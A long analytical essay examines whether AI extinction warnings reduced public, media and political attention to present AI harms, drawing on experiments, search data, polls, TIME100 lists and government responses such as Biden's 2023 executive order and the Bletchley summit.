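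Coverage of existential risk could still have greatly reduced coverage of one other subject. In the global count, about 2,120 articles mentioned discrimination and about 1,180 mentioned existential risk. If all 1,180 had been about discrimination instead, that subject would have had over 50% more coverage. This assumption is extreme, since some of those articles probably discussed discrimination as well, and editors could have replaced the others with articles about anything. Even so, existential risk's small share of total coverage does not prove that the effect on researchers who study bias was small.

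The comparisons over time give some evidence that coverage of extinction did not displace coverage of other risks. The number of Swedish opinion articles about short-term risk grew faster than the number about long-term risk, and the popular news sites gave more space to both extinction and crime, cheating and job loss. But both comparisons are between coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch, so they cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

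A better test would count stories about each risk day by day around every major warning, and separate the stories that followed a new incident from the rest. GDELT records when articles appeared, so researchers could run this test on the warnings of 2023 as well as on Coxon's resignation. They would need separate counts for newscasts and front pages, where space is fixed.

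## Whether extinction warnings lowered public concern about present harms

In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people who had just read headlines about AI destroying humanity took its present harms about as seriously as people who had read no headlines (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether the warnings make individuals less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. Google searches and opinion polls cover longer periods but are harder to interpret because so much else was happening in AI at the time.

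### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and divided them into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's texts described AI as a threat to human existence, another's described its present harms, and the third's described its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

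They ran the first study on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The main questions asked people to rate extinction risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- capability, or how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or how likely the outcome was within the next ten years;
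- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it occurred.

The first study used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in the second study and used all three measures in the third.

The extinction headlines made extinction seem more plausible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This check was necessary because headlines too weak to change views about extinction were very unlikely to change views about anything else. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

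| Measure | Study | Scale | Change in rating of present harms | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

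A P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi specified 69 hypotheses in advance, so without an adjustment, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes were upward, and the only significant one was an increase. The one fall came in the second study, in May, when people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study was larger and found a slight rise. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. But half the participants in May were British, so the headlines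 could have had a real effect on British readers that an American sample would miss. The May participants also each rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. A simple average of the two results is a small fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

In the third study, every group rated AI as both more capable of causing present harms than extinction and more likely to cause them. The two kinds of risk received similar scores for impact, even though extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some people may have given a high score to anything serious, which leaves little room on a ten-point scale to score extinction higher.

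The paper's title is stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also more careful than the title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

### What five headlines cannot show

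Participants read the headlines and answered in the same sitting. Months of coverage could have a larger effect as it accumulates, or a smaller one as people get used to it. By 2024, participants had also lived through a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had already lowered concern about bias, they would have lowered it in the control group too, so the experiments could not have detected the drop.

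Respondents also rated harms that the questionnaire named for them, so someone who had not thought about facial recognition for months could still call it serious. The experiments measured worry, not attention, and people can stay worried about a problem while paying less attention to it, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. Extinction warnings might still reduce the time people spend thinking about present harms.

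A person can give two risks the maximum score, but lawmakers and funders often have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

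Longer exposure can change beliefs about extinction considerably, at least among people who choose it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered it. The survey covered only catastrophic risk, but a survey at a similar event that also asked about fraud or job loss before and after would test displacement more rigorously than an experiment using five headlines.

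### Google searches after the warnings of 2023

Grunewald's search model, part of his December 2023 case against the distraction argument, used behaviour outside a survey. He took Google search data from January 2022 onwards and estimated how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with near-term harms work. Written as equations, his assumptions were roughly:

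S = βX + γG + u

X = δG + v

S is search interest in one of the 14 subjects, X is interest in extinction risk and G is general interest in AI. The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects S and X, respectively. G can increase both S and X, and the coefficient β measures the direct effect of X on S. The estimate of β is valid only if u, v and the causes of G are independent of one another.

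Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series usually varies. A change of 0.3 would move a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile, which he considered a fairly weak effect. Four of the 14 estimates had 95% intervals that excluded zero.

| Search subject | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change in searches after the warnings gained attention |
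|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Grunewald found that interest in extinction did not reduce interest in present harms, and he names copyright as the only possible exception. But his interval for AI ethics also excludes zero. The estimated loss is small, but he should have mentioned it alongside copyright because "AI ethics" is the usual name of the field whose members said they were losing attention. The other ten estimates, including those for algorithmic bias, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, could not be distinguished from zero.

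The last column compares average searches after the warnings gained attention with the average between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. Searches for copyright and AI ethics increased the most of all 14 subjects, although their estimates were negative. Searches for Bender fell slightly, even though Bender had the highest positive estimate. If the model is right, other causes more than offset the losses for copyright and AI ethics and the gain for Bender.

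General interest in AI could distort these estimates in either direction. ChatGPT's popularity led people to look up both extinction and bias, and the model is meant to subtract this shared cause. But if the measure of general interest misses part of it, the remainder is counted as an effect of extinction, and the two concerns appear to raise each other more than they do.

The opposite error is also possible, because the warnings may have increased general interest in AI. Someone who heard about Geoffrey Hinton's resignation might have searched for "AI", come across the Algorithmic Justice League, and then searched for that too. The model includes no effect of interest in extinction on general interest, so it would count the second search as a result of general interest and miss some of the warnings' contribution to interest in present harms.

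Lawsuits could produce a negative estimate even if extinction warnings didn't displace concern about present harms. The comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI over copyright in July 2023, when searches about extinction had already fallen from their peak in late May. Interest in copyright rose as interest in extinction fell, but the plaintiffs would presumably have sued anyway. Many searches for "copyright" also have nothing to do with AI.

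As a check, Grunewald estimated the effect on searches for well-known people who work on catastrophic risk. Most of the estimates were positive, as he expected, but they were no larger than those for critics of the warnings. The figure for Eliezer Yudkowsky was 0.1, a quarter of Bender's. Reporters covering the extinction statement may have brought Bender new readers by quoting her against it. Or the model may not separate interest in extinction from interest in AI very well.

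Searches over a longer period suggest that extinction never competed strongly with present harms for public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Extinction searches peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but from a very low base, and the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 hardly affected them. Searches for AI suicide rose after deaths linked to chatbots and were much more common in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Searches for AI regulation were close to zero until then.

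Trippenbach and colleagues also found a smaller peak in extinction searches in mid-August, which they attributed to the suicide story. If they are right, a present harm drew attention to extinction. But the Raines did not sue until 26 August.

### Polls before and after 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 exposed the public to far more talk of extinction than any experiment could. If such talk lowers concern about present harms, polls should show less concern after the resignation than before it. Testing this requires polls that asked the same question both times, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-term data on opinions about AI are rare.

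Differences in question wording can be larger than any effect of the news. Before the surge in 2026, pollsters asked Americans in several ways whether AI would reduce the number of jobs. The share who expected a reduction was 63% in an Economist/YouGov poll covered in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 70% in March, and Gallup (2026), which asked about the next ten years, found 79%. The 16-point difference between the first and last figures could be mistaken for a rise over time, but it may come entirely from the questions.

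The table shows only repeated questions. The first three rows come from Quinnipiac and the last from Gallup.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
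| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 73% (2025), 79% (2026, before the surge) |

Only the first question has an answer from after 8 September, and the balance of expected harm and good hardly changed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, also found that 34% expected more good than harm, the same as in March. The large increase in pessimism came in the year before, along with the increase in worry about jobs. Comparing September 2026 only with 2025 would wrongly credit Coxon with that earlier increase.

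A two-point fall does not establish whether the surge lowered concern. If each poll had a margin of error of three points, the real change could have been between a fall of about six points and a rise of about two. The question is also not specifically about bias, fraud or misinformation, although the phrase "day-to-day life" suggests such harms. Apparently no pollster has yet published results for an identical question about jobs, misinformation or misuse asked both shortly before and shortly after the resignation.

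Concern about extinction was high after the surge, but it is hard to say how much of it was new. In the same Quinnipiac release, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In June, a poll by The Argument, a political magazine, had found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The three polls offered different answer options, so comparing them can't show whether concern rose.

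YouGov's surveys suggest that worry about AI was growing. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. Among American liberals, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The comparison covers three years of news, so September's news can explain at most part of the change. YouGov also reported rising concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, and found the same trend in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

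Worries about everyday harms remained prominent alongside the extinction warnings. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried in mid-September that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and Americans were also concerned that AI might take jobs. In October, privacy and trust were the concerns that stood out in YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Privacy would be an unlikely main concern a few weeks later if the warnings had stopped people worrying about present harms.

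Three weeks after a surge in attention that was mostly about AI acting by itself, Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Some 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This doesn't show that present harms worried people more than catastrophe, because the first answer would also cover a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon.

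### Whether the same people hold both worries

Overall percentages can stay the same while people's views change in opposite directions. For example, people who become frightened of extinction might care less about misinformation while others care more, leaving the public's average concern unchanged.

The available figures suggest that few people worry about extinction instead of present harms. In an early 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, about 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Since only 16% were not concerned about misinformation, at least 25% of Americans must have been concerned about both misinformation and extinction. That is about six in ten of those who feared extinction,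 and the true overlap was probably larger.

People can worry about both extinction and present harms without one worry increasing the other. Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and found that extinction and present harms formed separate groups, so participants were not just expressing a general dislike of AI. Separate groups can still be correlated, however, so this result does not show that the two worries compete. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause both kinds of harm, though the third study gave only weak support for the increase in ratings for present harms.

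Politics may link concern about extinction with concern about present harms more strongly than it used to. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, but they differ by 17 points in YouGov's latest figures. In its September poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If people learn from political allies that AI is dangerous in several ways, both concerns could rise in the same party without either one causing the other.

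Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar mix of concerns in June 2025, when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They used software to sort people into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. One group, which they named "World Guardians", worried more than average about climate change, and 57% of its members were concerned about AI decisions in warfare and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. Members also mentioned job loss, deepfakes and scams. However, the researchers singled out this group partly because it was politically active and concerned about AI, so its many worries are less surprising than they would be in a random sample.

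Asking the same people repeatedly would give the clearest answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 American adults about AI twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. If it asked them the same questions after September, researchers could see whether people who became more worried about extinction became less worried about anything else.

### Whether extinction messages move people to act

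Worries affect politics mainly when people consider them important enough to act on, and the June poll by The Argument suggests that few people see extinction that way. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of the 3,008 voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The 27% of voters who thought extinction likely were made up of 25% who did not put AI in their top two and about 2% who did. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the share of all voters.

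AI ranks so low among the public's priorities that extinction and bias can take little attention from each other. Both lose attention mainly to the economy, healthcare and other established issues. The 6% figure predates Coxon's posts and may have risen since.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings are a poor way to build lasting public pressure. They have an interest in the matter, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences that campaigns about AI risk could mobilise, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They consider extinction a real danger, but recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will produce rules that also help prevent extinction.

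They gave three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They conceded that they had no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected both opinion and policy. They replied that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many people still remembered the Second World War.

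Their own test, on 20–21 October 2025, used 1,063 Americans and 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

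This method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-scoring theme could still persuade many people. It also records what people think would persuade them, which may differ from what does. The focus groups gave reason for caution about the winning theme too. Participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and many thought it was their responsibility to retrain. Weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well as a theme, so the weakness may be specific to extinction or loss of control.

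If extinction messages are less motivating, a surge in them could hurt work on near-term harms even when nobody worries less about those harms. A news programme that gives ten minutes to extinction instead of a chatbot lawsuit would be replacing a story that makes viewers call their representatives with one that makes them anxious without moving them to act. The Zurich experiments would not detect this loss, because they mainly measured how people judged the risks. Hoes and Gilardi included petition questions in their earlier studies, but their published test of distraction relies on judgments of capability, likelihood and impact.

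Trippenbach and colleagues wrote ten months before Coxon resigned, when the extinction statement was the most successful warning they could cite. After the resignation, the *Politico* poll found that 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But answering a poll takes much less commitment than joining a campaign, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggested membership and donation records as a better measure of lasting mobilisation.

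## Whether prestige lists and famous names changed who was heard

In September 2023, three months after the extinction statement, TIME magazine published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. About 17 of them worked mainly on harms AI already causes, and about 10 mainly on catastrophic risk. Warnings about extinction had evidently not pushed the best-known advocates of work on current harms out of public view. But such recognition may not make reporters or officials more likely to call.

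### How recognition could shift an agenda

A list of influential people gives reporters on deadline and legislative aides planning hearings names that somebody else has already vetted. If the list favours one camp, that camp's experts may get more calls, and each appearance makes them a more obvious choice for the next. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the gospel verse in which those who have plenty receive more.

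A famous name can greatly change how experts judge the same work. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's name.

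Another honour seems to do much less for an established career. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, studied scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. They compared citations to papers the winners had published before the appointment with citations to closely matched papers by other scientists. The winners' papers gained only a few extra citations, and only for a short time. The gain was larger for winners who had relatively low status beforehand. If lists work the same way, a place on TIME's should matter more to a union organiser than to Geoffrey Hinton.

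### The first TIME100 AI list

According to Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, TIME's editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations and cut hundreds of nominations to 100 people. The editor who led the work wanted industry leaders, outsiders grappling with ethical questions, and innovators addressing social problems. The number of critics on the list therefore partly reflects a decision to include them. TIME had also helped spread the extinction warnings that spring by publishing Eliezer Yudkowsky's article and a cover about whether AI could end humanity.

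The Daily Tribune printed the names and roles but left out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who appears in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). The table below assigns a person to a camp if their main public work on AI in 2023 was research, advocacy or policy on that camp's risks. Running an AI company does not count, even for executives who signed the extinction statement.

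| TIME's category | Near-term harms | Catastrophic risk | Neither, or hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Innovators | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Shapers | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Thinkers | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 17 | 10 | 73 |

The near-term harms group includes Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Meredith Whittaker, Deborah Raji and Emily Bender, as well as Richard Mathenge, who organised African content moderators, and Kelly McKernan, an artist who had sued AI image companies. The catastrophic risk group includes Hinton, Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

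Seven people were hard to place: Jack Clark, Tristan Harris, Shane Legg, Ziad Obermeyer, Sneha Revanur, Ilya Sutskever and Yi Zeng. Counting all of them except Obermeyer, who is best known for exposing racial bias in health software, in the catastrophic risk group would raise it to 16. Adding the signatories Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei would put it ahead. So the list is better evidence that both camps were prominent than it is for any ranking of them.

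Company leaders gained more from the list than either camp. The Daily Tribune counted 43 corporate leaders and founders, compared with 27 people in the two camps combined. If editors and officials used the list as a directory, they would mostly have contacted people in industry.

### The editions since 2023

No comparable count was possible for the later editions, but both camps continued to appear. The 2024 cover featured Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman from OpenAI, and Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the industry's power, according to the picture credits from TIME (2024). Climate Change AI (2025) noted that its founding member Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's energy use, was on the 2024 list and that its co-founder Priya Donti was on the 2025 list. The 2025 list also included Russell and Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI's effects on work,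 according to the news aggregator Particle.news in *TIME Unveils 2025 TIME100 AI, Naming 100 People Shaping Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Only 16 of the people on TIME's 2025 list had appeared on an earlier one, so being listed evidently does not bring much further recognition from TIME, perhaps because a yearly list needs new names. For 2026, the editors looked for people who represented the year's key AI stories and had the most practical influence, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *《时代》2026年度AI百大人物* (2026). Because the list is chosen partly from news stories, it is bound to resemble the news, whether or not it influences later coverage.

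TIME published the 2026 edition on 27 August, 12 days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it cannot reflect that surge. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026) reported that TIME's editor, Sam Jacobs, called the year in AI "explosive and divisive". The list included Senator Bernie Sanders, who told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence", and Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Sanders also campaigns on AI and jobs, so he does not clearly belong to either camp.

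The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, argued that such critics differed from those of 2023, whom it described as worried researchers inside the field. That overstates the change, because the first list also included Mathenge, two members of Congress and the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager. But Sanders and Shuler speak for much larger organisations than most of the earlier critics did.

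The same commentary pointed out that asking prominent people for names partly measures whom the industry wants recognised. Deloitte sponsored the 2026 list, and TIME invited its sponsors' executives to a dinner with some of the people on it. The State of AI found no sign that sponsors had influenced the choices. In 2023, Jacobs disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI companies.

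TIME gave its best-known honour, Person of the Year, to "the Architects of AI" in 2025, the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI", according to Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI as its 2025 Person of the Year* (2025). Jacobs described the award as a way to "focus the world's attention" on influential people, according to TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year*. The 2025 award directed that attention to people building AI, some of whom had also warned about it.

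Work on near-term harms had won this kind of recognition before the extinction warnings. Nature named Gebru one of ten people who shaped science in 2021, and TIME named her one of the world's 100 most influential people in 2022. Bengio joined TIME's list in 2024.

### Hinton's Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2024, Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton's main contribution was the Boltzmann machine, a network he and colleagues developed in the 1980s that learns the typical patterns in its data. The prize for this work confirms that he understands how neural networks learn, but it had nothing to do with his warnings and isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

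Hinton still used the occasion to talk about risk. On the day of the announcement, he told reporters he feared that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. Although he is famous for that warning, his list of dangers in his Nobel banquet speech in December began with present harms, including divisive online content, mass surveillance and phishing. He then turned to engineered viruses, autonomous weapons and, finally, the threat from machines more intelligent than people.

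Later that month, The Guardian reported that Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. The article mentioned the Nobel, but its headline called him the "Godfather of AI", which had been his nickname for years. The organisers of the October 2025 superintelligence letter also listed the prize beside his name. Both mentions gave readers a reason to listen to him, although he had not won the prize for any finding about extinction.

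Hopfield, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, had signed the pause letter and called recent progress in AI unnerving, but he never became a regular commentator on extinction risk. That may be largely because he was 91 when he won. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and reporters have often quoted him dismissing their fears, so a famous award can add weight to either side of the argument.

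The economist Daron Acemoglu won a Nobel six days after Hinton, for research on how institutions affect prosperity. He had warned for years about AI's effects on workers and democracy. In 2021 he complained that people feared the wrong kind of AI, which prompted Scott Alexander to write a reply about competing worries. Acemoglu's prize meant that a Nobel laureate was now also warning about AI's near-term harms, though neither he nor Hinton had won for warnings about AI.

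Apparently nobody has compared how often or how prominently the press reported Hinton's warnings before and after he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. Any such comparison would have to account for his existing fame. His departure from Google had been front-page news 17 months earlier, and most editors who covered AI already knew his views by the time he won.

### Followers in 2023

Erich Grunewald tracked how many Twitter followers prominent advocates of near-term harms work had gained since just before ChatGPT's release. Their follower growth did not slow during or after the coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023, and it seems to have sped up. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon afterwards.

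As with the searches for Bender, one likely reason is that reporters wanted critics to quote. Whittaker, for instance, gave several interviews disputing Hinton's claims. If she gained followers that way, her audience grew because of the warnings, though some of them may have come for the argument about extinction and had little interest in surveillance or bias. General interest in AI was also growing quickly, and Narayanan was writing a popular newsletter about it.

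More followers do not necessarily mean more influence. *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) found that the users with the most followers were not necessarily the ones others mentioned or retweeted. Follower counts are an even weaker measure of influence over laws or research budgets. Grunewald's data makes it unlikely that the advocates he charted lost their audience, but his chart covered only one camp, so it cannot show whether Hinton and Yudkowsky gained more followers.

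### Who gets credit for warning

Some critics of the coverage in spring 2023 said that women had been warning about AI for years, and that the press paid attention only when a famous man gave the warning. O'Neil (2023) made this case in the Rolling Stone article *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, which profiled Gebru, Buolamwini, Rumman Chowdhury and others. Gebru had lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru.

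When CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 about Google's treatment of Gebru, he said her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker told Fast Company that it was disappointing to hear Hinton's warnings because he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took much greater risks with their careers.

Hinton got more coverage than Gebru, but he was more famous, and he was warning about a different danger when millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. Men who had warned about extinction before him also got less attention. Yudkowsky had made the argument since the 2000s and Russell had published a book on it in 2019, but neither had caused a surge like the one that followed Hinton's interview. This suggests that fame and timing mattered a great deal.

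But fame correlates with gender. Only three women had won the Turing Award by 2023, so reporters looking for the most decorated computer scientist will nearly always find a man. The two camps also differ in gender. At least 12 of the 17 people in the near-term harms group on TIME's first list were women, compared with one of the 10 in the catastrophic risk group. Any shift in attention from the near-term harms camp to the catastrophic risk camp would therefore move it from women to men, even if no editor cared about a source's gender.

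A fairer test would compare how often reporters quoted men and women of similar standing within the same camp. Apparently nobody has published such a comparison for AI coverage.

### Whether being listed changed anything

There appears to be no published evidence that a place on TIME's list changed anyone's funding, testimony or citations, though the list did produce publicity. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) celebrated Narayanan, his co-author Sayash Kapoor and four alumni, and the State of AI noted that companies had press releases out within hours of the 2026 edition. These announcements show that institutions value the honour, but not that a journalist or an official acted on it.

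Several opportunities that might look like results of the first list came before it:

- Buolamwini testified to a House committee about facial recognition in 2019.
- Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023.
- The Ford Foundation made new grants to Buolamwini's and Gebru's organisations in August 2023.
- Raji, Chowdhury and Harris attended a Senate forum on AI six days after the list came out, but the organisers had invited the guests earlier.

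In his TIME profile, which CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) quotes, Russell said that expressions of concern by leading scientists, including the pause letter, had "made governments receptive". His explanation of why politicians had begun to listen did not depend on personal fame.

Researchers could test the list's effect with the matching method that Azoulay and colleagues used, counting invitations to testify and new grants as well as citations. The nominees TIME turned down in 2023 would make a good comparison group if the magazine released their names.

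## Whether laws and government programmes followed the coverage

Governments responded within weeks to several surges in AI coverage, but mostly with summits, bills and speeches. The laws that took effect had usually originated before the coverage, and many dealt with harms AI already causes. Binding rules followed most quickly after coverage of the sexual deepfakes of January 2026. Extinction warnings had slower and less certain effects.

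### The American order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens by listing dangers such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and risks to national security. Four of its eight guiding principles concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and one concerns safety and security.

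The order also set rules for "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their safety tests of the largest ones. The definition gives three examples of such threats: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Only the last resembles what Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about, and the order's opening sections do not mention extinction.

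Work on parts of the order began before the warnings. Its provisions on discrimination build on a risk management framework from January 2023 and on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The rules for powerful models probably came later. Officials said they were still developing the order in July 2023, when the White House announced the AI companies' voluntary commitments.

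Given these dates, the spring warnings could have had some influence, but GPT-4 had also impressed and worried officials. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself, heard cloned voices, and become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

The administration did not neglect bias and fraud, as it presumably would have if extinction had distracted it. Joy Buolamwini, who complained that same month that talk of hypothetical harms shifted legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on AI-generated content, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. None of these became law that year, and neither did any bill on catastrophic AI risk.

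### Bletchley and the later summits

The extinction warnings had more visible influence in Britain. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. His government was already planning a taskforce on advanced models by mid-March, before the pause letter, but the warnings may explain why he chose safety as the summit's theme.

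At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered catastrophic risks from misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered harm to society, including threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness.

The organisers had explained this choice beforehand in the UK government's guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed" by existing processes. They pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and to a UK white paper on AI regulation. They also wanted only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. Officials kept pointing to the other forums, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

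The international part of this explanation is fairly well supported. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature, and Britain signed it the same day. The domestic part is weaker, because the white paper left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. A few days before the summit, Britain's Online Safety Act did make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But ministers had begun work on that law in 2019, and it does not deal with biased hiring software or job losses.

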